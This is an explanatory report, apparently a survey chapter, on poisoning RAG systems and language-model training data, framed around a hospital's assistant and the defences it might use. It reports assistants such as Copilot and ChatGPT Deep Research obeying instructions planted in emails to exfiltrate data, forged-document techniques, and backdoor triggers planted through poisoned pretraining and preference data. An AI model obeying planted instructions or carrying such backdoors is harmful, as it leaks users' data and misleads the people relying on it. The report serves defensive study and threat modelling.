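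Two features of the test favoured the attacker. The questions had short factual answers, and the system answered only 70% of those from Natural Questions correctly before the attack, so on some questions the forgeries did not have to overturn a correct answer. The attacker also added as many passages as the system retrieved, so the forgeries could fill the whole context.

When the system retrieves more than five passages, some of them must be genuine. With 50 passages retrieved, black-box success on HotpotQA fell to 41%. But in *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the attack with 50 passages and measured 87% on the same benchmark. They used GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM 2 and generated new poisoned passages, and either change could have affected the result. The gap is large enough to be a good reason not to assume that a success rate measured on one system applies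 to another.

### One document instead of five

An outsider may get only one chance to add a document, and five memos about the same drug would look odd. Later attacks therefore use a single document per question. PoisonedRAG does much worse under this limit. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured its success rate at 52% to 69% on Natural Questions, depending on the language model.

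The CorruptRAG attack uses a forged document to discredit the competing passages. The document begins with the question, says that the correct answer is outdated, and presents the false one as confirmed by the latest data. This exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information. With one document per question and no access to the embedding model, the attack succeeded on 85% to 97% of the Natural Questions sample across four OpenAI models.

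The attacker needs to know the correct answer as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker can get the answer by asking the system first, which requires query access. If the answer is a published dose limit, the attacker can look it up instead.

A second version of CorruptRAG has a language model rewrite the document as ordinary prose, so that it can also affect the answers to related questions. For example, a document written only to change the answer to "What century do we live in?" may not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?", while the rewritten document is meant to change both.

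*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that tries to make one document more convincing than several genuine ones. A language model first lists the people, places and relations in the target question. It then writes a passage that connects all of them to the false answer, and revises the passage until nothing is missing. Last, it adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The attacker needs to know the question and be able to add one document to the corpus.

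On the benchmarks' original corpora, with five passages retrieved, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions across six language models. Chang and colleagues also report how often each kind of document reached the top five. Dividing the success rate by that figure gives an estimate of the second factor in the formula. For Natural Questions:

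| Single document | Retrieved | Success, average of six models | Success when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% | 56% | 58% |
| AuthChain's linked evidence only | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| AuthChain's endorsement only | 65% | 55% | 85% |
| Complete AuthChain document | 94% | 78% | 83% |

PoisonedRAG's document reached the model slightly more often than AuthChain's but led it to give the attacker's answer much less often. The endorsement in AuthChain's document accounted for most of its influence on the answer, while the linked evidence kept the document near the top of the ranking.

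In a separate experiment, false endorsements made false documents much more effective. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and mixed false documents with genuine ones. When three-quarters of the documents were genuine, plain false documents misled GPT-4o on only 2.5% of questions, but false documents with endorsements misled it on 46.1%.

AuthChain succeeded less often when three rounds of related discussion came before the target question. With GPT-3.5, its success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier discussion may contain evidence for the right answer. They also note that they tested mainly factual questions and public sources such as Wikipedia. Results could differ for a private corpus with strict access controls or expert review.

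### ToxicRAG and its small corpora

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that presents a false claim as an update to accepted knowledge. The document states that the old answer used to be accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites authorities as now supporting the new one. A language model then checks whether the document produces the false answer and revises it up to twice. The attacker adds one document per question and needs no access to the victim's models.

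ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. It matched or beat four rival attacks in every comparison. However, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, instead of millions. For 100 target questions, they added 100 forged passages to each corpus. Nearly half of the Natural Questions corpus was therefore poison, a proportion that a hospital is unlikely to face.

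Lu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as results for the full corpora. Other limits they list are that the four victim models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, that the attacker had to know the question, and that an automatic judge scored the answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and the compared attacks may not have faced the same sample of questions.

The variation between runs looks large. With Llama 3 8B and the default embedding model, ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions in the main test but 71% in a later comparison of embedding models with the same stated settings. Its lead over the best rival on that benchmark was smaller than this gap, at five to nine points, so the evidence that it is the stronger attack is weak.

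On MS-MARCO, the largest of the three corpora, the retriever returned the intended forgery for at most 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The models must therefore have adopted the false claim in over 90% of the cases where they saw it, so ToxicRAG's main difficulty there was getting its forgeries retrieved.

### Questions the attacker can't predict

In all these attacks, the attacker writes a document for a known question. Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attack papers in which the attacker has a broader aim, such as changing the answers to unknown future questions or extracting records whose contents the attacker doesn't know.

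An attacker can get one passage retrieved for many questions by placing its embedding near the middle of theirs. In a two-dimensional example, the embeddings of three questions about a drug point at 0°, 20° and 40°, and a passage needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to make the top five. A passage at 0° matches the first question exactly but scores 1.00, 0.94 and 0.77 across the three, so it misses the third. A passage at 20° scores 0.94, 1.00 and 0.94 and reaches all three. It would also reach a new question at 30°, which the attacker never saw, with a score of 0.98.

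*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) applies this idea to real embedding models with a method called GASLITE. The method uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the text would move its embedding, to make the attacker's content rank highly for unseen questions about a concept. The attacker therefore needs the weights of the embedding model or of one that behaves similarly. Keeping the model private may matter more here than against PoisonedRAG, where the attacker can copy the question. GASLITE targets the search ranking, and a passage that ranks well must still influence the language model's answer.

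According to Xu and colleagues, UniC-RAG groups a varied set of target questions into clusters and optimises a small number of passages to be retrieved and to influence the answers. The questions share this pool of passages instead of each having a fixed number.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to change the opinion a RAG system expresses about a topic. The attack succeeds if it shifts the stance of many answers, so there may be no single false answer to look for. For instance, a drug company's rival might want every answer about a drug to make it sound slightly more worrying. A doctor who read one of these answers would have no obvious error to report.

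### Passages that make the system refuse

An attacker can also stop the assistant from answering. Xu and colleagues describe blocker documents, which rank highly for a question and lead the model to refuse or say it lacks the information. The attacker still has to add a document, but it doesn't need to contain a believable false answer. The retrieval condition is the same as before, and the second factor becomes the probability that the model refuses after seeing the passage.

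Developers often deliberately make it easy for a model to refuse. The PoisonedRAG test, for example, instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer in the passages. This is sensible in a hospital, where a guess about a dose could be dangerous, but an attacker can exploit the same instruction to make the model refuse questions it should answer. Staff may also mistake these refusals for ordinary caution. If the assistant refuses only questions about one antidote, staff may not notice until a doctor urgently needs the answer.

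### Attacks on agents and their memory

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. Zou and colleagues tested their black-box attack on an agent that ran its own searches before answering. With five poisoned passages per question, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, well below the rates for the simple RAG system. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, so a passage that begins with the user's question no longer matches the query almost perfectly.

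Some agents keep a memory of past tasks and retrieve similar ones when they start a new task, so this memory is also a retrieval corpus. Xu and colleagues explain that AgentPoison and MINJA plant records in it that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. Suppose the hospital's agent drafts prescriptions and looks up earlier cases as examples. A planted case with a doubled dose could lead it to draft the same dose for a new patient. Success is therefore measured by whether the agent takes a harmful action, which it might do without ever stating a false fact.

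More people may be able to write to an agent's memory than to a document library. If the agent saves its conversations, anyone who talks to it can add to its memory without uploading a file. The agent may also save tasks it handled using a planted case, which adds more bad examples to its memory. A threat model that lists only the people who can file documents would miss both routes.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

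The four attacks on known questions all have published results on Natural Questions, which makes them look easy to compare:

| Attack | Documents per question | What the attacker knows | Victim system | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5 | The question | 2.7 million passages; eight models | 88–97% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The question and the correct answer | Public benchmark; four OpenAI models | 85–97% |
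| AuthChain | 1 | The question | The benchmark's original corpus; six models | 74–81% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | The question | 115–127 genuine passages; four small models | 86–91% |

These ranges are weak evidence of which attack is stronger, because results for the same attack vary widely between tests. Three of the papers tested PoisonedRAG with one document per question on this benchmark. It succeeded 52% to 69% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test, 44% to 67% in Chang and colleagues', and 30% to 46% in Lu and colleagues'. The template version of CorruptRAG scored 89% to 97% in its own paper and 47% to 58% in Lu and colleagues' retest.

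The studies used different corpora, questions, embedding models and language models, and they scored the attacks differently. Chang and colleagues searched the output for the false answer, as Zou and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the answer adopted the false claim, and excluded cases where the system had given that answer before the attack. Researchers also choose how much effort to put into reproducing a rival's method.

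The other attacks are even harder to place on the same scale because their outcomes differ: a passage's rank for unseen questions, a shift in opinion, a refusal or an agent's harmful action. An attack with a 60% chance of changing every answer about a topic could do far more damage than one with a 97% chance of changing a single answer.

None of the four tests in the table used a leading model from 2026, so current assistants could do better or worse. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. On Natural Questions, AuthChain succeeded more often against GPT-4o (81%) than against GPT-3.5 (74%).

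### What a threat model should ask

The team should first ask who can add a document. That includes anyone who can email the mailbox, edit a website that the software collects, or create a record in an agent's memory. The team should also ask how many documents each of them can add. Given the single-document attacks, a limit on uploads doesn't rule out poisoning, since one forged memo may be enough to corrupt one dose limit.

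The speed at which new documents enter the index also matters. On a public website, a false edit has to survive until the software next collects the page. If the hospital indexes its mailbox once a night, someone has a few hours to notice a strange memo. If it indexes new mail within seconds, an attacker who can also query the assistant can add a document, ask the question, see what went wrong and send a better version. The black-box tests of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG didn't allow such trial and error on the victim system, so their results may understate what this attacker could do.

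Finally, the team needs to know how many passages the model sees after any re-ranking. Retrieving more passages weakened PoisonedRAG in its original test, but Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptRAG worked about equally well with 5 to 30. The passages' relevance also matters. When Zhang and colleagues examined 50 ordinary questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. In the hospital, the new dose limit may appear only in the pharmacist's memo. The forged memo would then compete with only one genuine passage, however many others the system retrieved.

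## Has retrieval poisoning reached deployed systems, and which defences hold?

Most published attack success rates come from test corpora that the researchers poisoned themselves. In live products, researchers have used planted emails to extract confidential data, and companies have tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

### Planted emails in commercial assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, so an employee's inbox is part of its corpus and anyone who knows the address can add to it. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack that exploited this. The attacker, who had no account at the company and couldn't query Copilot, sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, Copilot followed the instructions and added an image to its answer, with the confidential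 data encoded in the image's web address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack succeeded even though Copilot had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove external links, and browser rules limiting which sites its pages could load content from. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw and demonstrated it in a controlled test, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation of it against customers.

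A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker's email contained instructions, hidden from human readers, that told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated controlled tests. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might not record it.

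Both emails contained instructions rather than false facts. They show that a stranger can get text into the model's input in a commercial product, but not how often that product would repeat a forged dose. Xu and colleagues also list ConfusedPilot, which plants instructions in enterprise documents.

Live products sometimes repeat false content. Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to unreliable web pages in the index. An attacker could have published the same kind of page on purpose.

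### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button's link contains a prewritten request to an AI assistant, with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An instruction stored in the assistant's memory can affect later conversations unrelated to the original page.

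Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for making them. These are counts of attempts, so we can't tell from them how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone made a worse decision because of it.

If a doctor clicked such a button on a drug company's page, the hospital's AI assistant could favour that company's products for months. Its statements could all be true, so checking its facts would not reveal the bias. The doctor could find the problem by reading what the assistant has stored, if the software allows it.

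It is harder to judge how often criminals use retrieval poisoning. EchoLeak sends data to an outside address, which an investigator can look for in network logs, but a forged dose leaves no such trace because the system works normally and the doctor sees what looks like an ordinary answer.

### Most defences act after the poison is in the corpus

Xu and colleagues sorted 56 defence papers by where each defence mainly acts, using stages that match those for attacks:

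| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Reading the retrieved passages | 1 | 21 |
| Disclosure of private data | 16 | 19 |

Two of the four corpus defences trace a bad answer back to its source. Only the other two deal with what enters the corpus and where it came from. D-RAG decentralises provenance records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link each answer to its evidence. The table may make this area look more neglected than it is, because ordinary security measures such as permissions and document approval also keep forgeries out, and organisations can use them without published research on RAG.

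The defence papers also cover a narrower range of attacks than the attack papers do. In the survey, which covers work up to April 2026, nearly half of the attack papers study attacks on unknown future questions or records. Only two defence papers address such attacks, and both protect private data, so no defence paper in the survey focuses on poisoning that targets unknown future questions.

Researchers rarely test their defences against an adaptive attacker. Xu and colleagues name two exceptions, RobustRAG and RAGShield. RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time, which could suit a corpus that contains many doses.

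### Keeping forged documents out

A forged memo can't affect an answer if it never enters the corpus. The hospital could hold everything that arrives by email until a pharmacist approves it, and index memos automatically only when they come from a pharmacist's account. Genuine warnings that arrive by email would then have to wait for approval too. The rule also fails against a stolen account or a dishonest pharmacist, and a busy reviewer may approve a forged memo that looks right.

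A record of each document's source is useful at later stages too. RA-RAG, one system in the survey, accounts for source credibility when it combines evidence. If the index stores the sender with every chunk, staff can also remove everything from a compromised account at once. The hospital's own systems must create this record, because the attacker controls the text of the memo. AuthChain's false endorsements were effective partly because the model had nothing to check them against.

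### Why filters miss well-written poison

Many filters look for passages that seem odd. A common measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity, so the measure is best suited to detecting attacks that scramble words. It is much worse at detecting forgeries written by a language model.

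Yang, Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of such forgeries in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026). On Natural Questions, genuine passages averaged 32 and forged ones 55, but the ranges overlap so much that any cut-off would either let through many forgeries or remove many genuine passages. The problem could be worse in a hospital, because a general model may predict drug names and dose tables poorly.

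Filters that compare embeddings face a similar difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that many pairs of genuine and forged passages were moderately or highly similar, which is expected because a forgery must be about the right subject to rank well. Suppose the pharmacist's memo lowers the daily limit from 3 g to 2 g, and the forged version says 4 g. The forgery can match the genuine memo in every other word, so it will be fluent and relevant, and a filter that doesn't know the correct dose can't detect it.

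Xu and colleagues therefore recommend defences based on provenance, the system's behaviour across many questions, and tests of which passage caused an answer.

### What a reranker adds

A reranker reads the question and a passage together, whereas the index compares embeddings computed separately. The reranker can therefore detect that a question copied into a passage doesn't fit the text after it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned rerankers on ordinary data, without poisoned examples. The system fetched 100 passages and the reranker chose five. The researchers also attached the question to every candidate passage, so that a poisoned passage gained no advantage by containing it.

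The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the language model and five forged passages per question. The last two attacks are Yang and colleagues' own:

| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85% | 27% |
| P²A, no access to the reranker | 92% | 63% |
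| P³A, with the reranker's weights | 82% | 72% |

The reranker also raised accuracy on unpoisoned questions from 33% to 37%, so it is worth having even if nobody attacks.

P²A gets past it by following the copied question with an encyclopaedia-style paragraph that gives the false answer at once and stays on the subject. Rerankers score passages like this highly. P³A also changes about five characters per passage to raise the reranker's score. With only one forged passage per question, P³A succeeded 59% of the time on Natural Questions and 32% on MS-MARCO.

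Keeping the reranker's weights secret would help only a little, since P²A works without them. An attacker can also tune a forgery against a public reranker and use it against a different one. On HotpotQA, forgeries tuned on one reranker succeeded 73% of the time against that reranker and 66% of the time against another.

The test system answered only 37% of unpoisoned questions correctly, even with the reranker, so a better assistant might resist more of these attacks. But a better reranker alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because it scores relevance, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one.

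### Answering from one passage at a time

Once a forged passage reaches the model, it can affect how the model treats the others, as when a CorruptRAG document calls the correct answer outdated. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues developed, prevents this by separating the passages. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, it works like this:

1. The system retrieves k passages.
2. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage.
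3. The system counts the answers and returns the most common one.

A forged passage therefore controls only one vote. It also takes a place in the top k, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. To find out whether an attacker with k′ forged passages could change the result, a tester removes the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages and counts the votes of the rest. If the leading answer has N₁ votes and the runner-up has N₂, the result is safe when

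N₁ − N₂ > k′

Suppose the system retrieves six passages about the dose limit and the attacker can forge one. Five genuine passages remain:

| Votes from the five genuine passages | Lead | Closest the attacker can get | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four for 2 g, one for 3 g | 3 | 4 to 2 | Yes |
| Three for 2 g, two for 3 g | 1 | 3 to 3 | No |
| One for 2 g, four without an answer | 1 | 1 to 1 | No |

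The last row applies to the hospital if only the pharmacist's memo contains the new limit. The hospital could improve its position by publishing each limit in several places that different people control.

Simple voting doesn't work for free text because it would count "2 g" and "two grams a day" as different answers. RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards keywords found in few answers and asks the model to answer from the rest, without showing it the passages again.

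In the test on short answers, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten passages produce one, the threshold is 2, so a single forged passage can't introduce its own keyword. It can if five or fewer passages produce an answer, because the threshold is then at most 1.

A version for longer texts adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token when it reads each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, so one forged passage can shift the totals only by a limited amount. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

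### What the certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test questions for which they can prove the answer stays correct whatever the forged passages contain. They retrieved ten passages and allowed one to be forged. Certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% on short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA benchmark, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. They used 100 questions from each benchmark.

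The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. Questions without a certificate may still be hard to attack. PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection attack succeeded in at most 15% of the researchers' attempts. Accuracy on unpoisoned short-answer questions fell by at most seven percentage points, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

The certificate fails if the attacker gets more than k′ forged passages into the results. Wei and colleagues tested this by retrieving five passages and planting between one and five forgeries from a mix of three attacks. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B:

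| Forged passages per question | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |

Yang and colleagues found similar results with five P³A forgeries, which succeeded 72% of the time without a defence and 69% of the time against RobustRAG. Neither finding contradicts the certificate, because the forgeries could take up every place among the retrieved passages. But a hospital that relies on RobustRAG must also limit how many passages an attacker can get retrieved.

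The hospital also cannot attach a certificate to the answer a doctor is reading, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of genuine passages. It works only on test questions for which staff already have both.

Separating the passages also makes it harder to combine facts. A doctor may need one memo on how two drugs interact and another on the dose limit. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Wei and colleagues found that with Llama 3.1 8B, RobustRAG answered 43% of unpoisoned questions correctly and the undefended system answered 55%. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the figures were 46% and 81%.

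### Searching again for evidence

ShieldRAG, which Wei and colleagues developed, uses the first search only to find possible answers:

1. A filter drops passages that share very few words with the question, and those that share suspiciously many, since an attacker may have copied the question into them.
2. The model answers from each remaining passage separately.
3. For each answer, the model rewrites the question to include it. The system searches again, leaving out the passages it used in step 2.
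4. The model removes conflicting and unsupported claims from the new passages. It then writes the final answer from what remains and from what it recalls without any documents.

With five forgeries per question from the same mix of attacks, ShieldRAG reduced attack success from 64% to 5% on Natural Questions, from 88% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 66% to 10% on MS-MARCO. The model's own knowledge may explain much of this:

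| Benchmark | Correct answers without any search | Correct answers with ShieldRAG and five forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 81% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 56% | 57% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 80% |

Under heavy poisoning, the defended system did about as well as a model that ignored the corpus. That is good enough when the model already knows the answer. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the second search found nothing useful, and the model answered from memory how many seasons a television series has. But the system would fail on a question about a dose limit that the hospital changed last week, because no model would have the new limit in memory.

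Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the thresholds of the word-overlap filter and uses a language model to rewrite the forgeries so that their word overlap falls between those thresholds. On HotpotQA, ten rewrites per question raised the number of forgeries that passed the filter from 1.1 to 2.3. Attack success rose only from 20% to 27%, so the later steps still provided some protection. The researchers didn't test an attacker who sees the final answers and adjusts the forgeries, or one who plants extra passages for the second search.

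ShieldRAG calls the language model nine times per question on average and takes nearly five times as long as an undefended system. That may be acceptable for questions about doses but wasteful for questions about parking.

### Three filters before the model

Bin Munir and colleagues' defence, TRIS, checks the retrieved passages before the model answers. One filter groups the passages using a different embedding model from the retriever's and keeps the largest group. Another removes passages whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. An optional third generates a language model's own answer, then removes passages that strongly contradict it unless there is evidence of a genuine update.

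With 50 passages retrieved, the first two filters cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the filter for copied questions alone reduced the success rate to 4%.

An attacker can evade that filter by rewording the question. On Natural Questions, almost all of the reworded forgeries still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two filters. Adding the third filter reduced the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who also know which model is used to group the passages or what the language model learned in training.

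Grouping only works with enough passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. In a small test with 30 questions and reworded forgeries, TRIS did no better than TrustRAG, an earlier defence that groups similar passages and compares them with the model's own knowledge.

The hospital pharmacist's memo contradicts what the model learned in training, because the limit has changed. If the third filter removes such contradictions, doctors may keep getting the old limit. If it accepts passages worded as updates, it may also accept a CorruptRAG forgery, which is written to look like one.

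This filter does nothing when the model has not learned an answer to the question. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and the filter kept every genuine passage. The other two filters removed all the forgeries in that test, but the hospital would have to rely on those two alone whenever its information is new to the model.

### Tracing the words behind an answer

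PoisonedRAG plants several passages that all support the same false answer. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for this repetition before the model answers. It calculates how much each token in a passage affects the model:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the passage, xᵢ is the embedding of its token i, and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change to the token would alter the probability of that phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It then joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If a word or phrase recurs in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation using that word or phrase as y. It raises an alarm if influential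 words still recur.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with five forged passages per question and five passages retrieved. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer 81% of the time, which would help staff search for other forgeries.

The false alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose doctors ask 10,000 questions a day and ten of them retrieve poisoned passages. TRACE would flag about nine of those ten and about 1,300 harmless questions, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen rather than an automatic block.

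Genuine passages can also agree with one another, and on 17 sets of clean passages that the researchers chose for their agreement, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. A single forged memo may escape TRACE because nothing has to recur. TRACE also requires access to the language model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model online usually won't have.

After someone reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which retrieved passages caused it, so that staff can delete them. When Chen and colleagues ran their own version against PoisonedRAG, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks, depending on the model and benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B it took about nine seconds per question, compared with just over one second for TRACE.

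To investigate an incident this way, the hospital needs a log of which passages the system used for each answer. Staff can also use the log to find which other doctors received the forged dose, contact them and check on their patients. But the investigation begins only when someone notices that an answer is wrong, and a doctor who trusts the assistant may have no reason to check.

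## How are training sets poisoned, and how much poison does it take?

Training-data poisoning is harder to undo than retrieval poisoning, because deleting a forged document doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. It is also slower, because the attacker must add the poisoned examples before training starts and can't see their effect until someone deploys the model.

The hospital depends on both the web text used to train its language model, which the hospital doesn't control at all, and the past cases its supplier uses for fine-tuning.

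### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison datasets that developers collect from the web.

The first is split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new images at the old addresses, so that later downloads pair the attacker's images with the original captions.

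At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on domains and controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison the dataset and found none.

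The second method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the whole site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The program that made the snapshots copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live page.

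Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of the image datasets, so their findings on both methods are best read as describing what was possible in 2023.

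### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker may not need to buy a domain or edit an encyclopaedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments left on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page would end up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

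= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750. The estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers inserted text into saved copies of pages, so it doesn't account for websites that block automated comments. It also relies on one public set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones. Advertisements didn't work for the attacker, because common crawlers don't save their text.

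### Contributors, annotators and feedback

Fine-tuning data usually come from people the developer has some relationship with, such as the clinic secretary who files case summaries or outside contractors hired to write examples. An attacker could join a team of contractors, but researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied the poisoning of web data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

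Annotators who compare answers can poison preference data without writing anything. In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels whenever a trigger phrase appears in the request. The reward model then learns to prefer the bad answer for requests containing the phrase, and so does the language model. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), attackers can use poisoned preferences to create a "universal sudo command", a trigger that works like an administrator's override.

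User feedback can give a much larger group the same way to poison the training set. If the supplier trains on answers that doctors rated highly, anyone with an account can contribute. Someone with several accounts could ask about the same drug many times and approve only answers that give the wrong dose. The supplier can reduce this risk by limiting how many ratings it uses from each account and by checking ratings of answers about doses before training.

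The supplier may also start from a dataset or a fine-tuned model that a stranger published. The publisher of a model controls all of its fine-tuning data, so the hospital's limits on contributors don't prevent the publisher from poisoning it.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

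The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

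### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need far more for the others:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
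|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

250 poisoned examples were enough in every row. A larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert poison without requiring more of it, so large models may be easier to poison than small ones.

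Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. With 1,000 training examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

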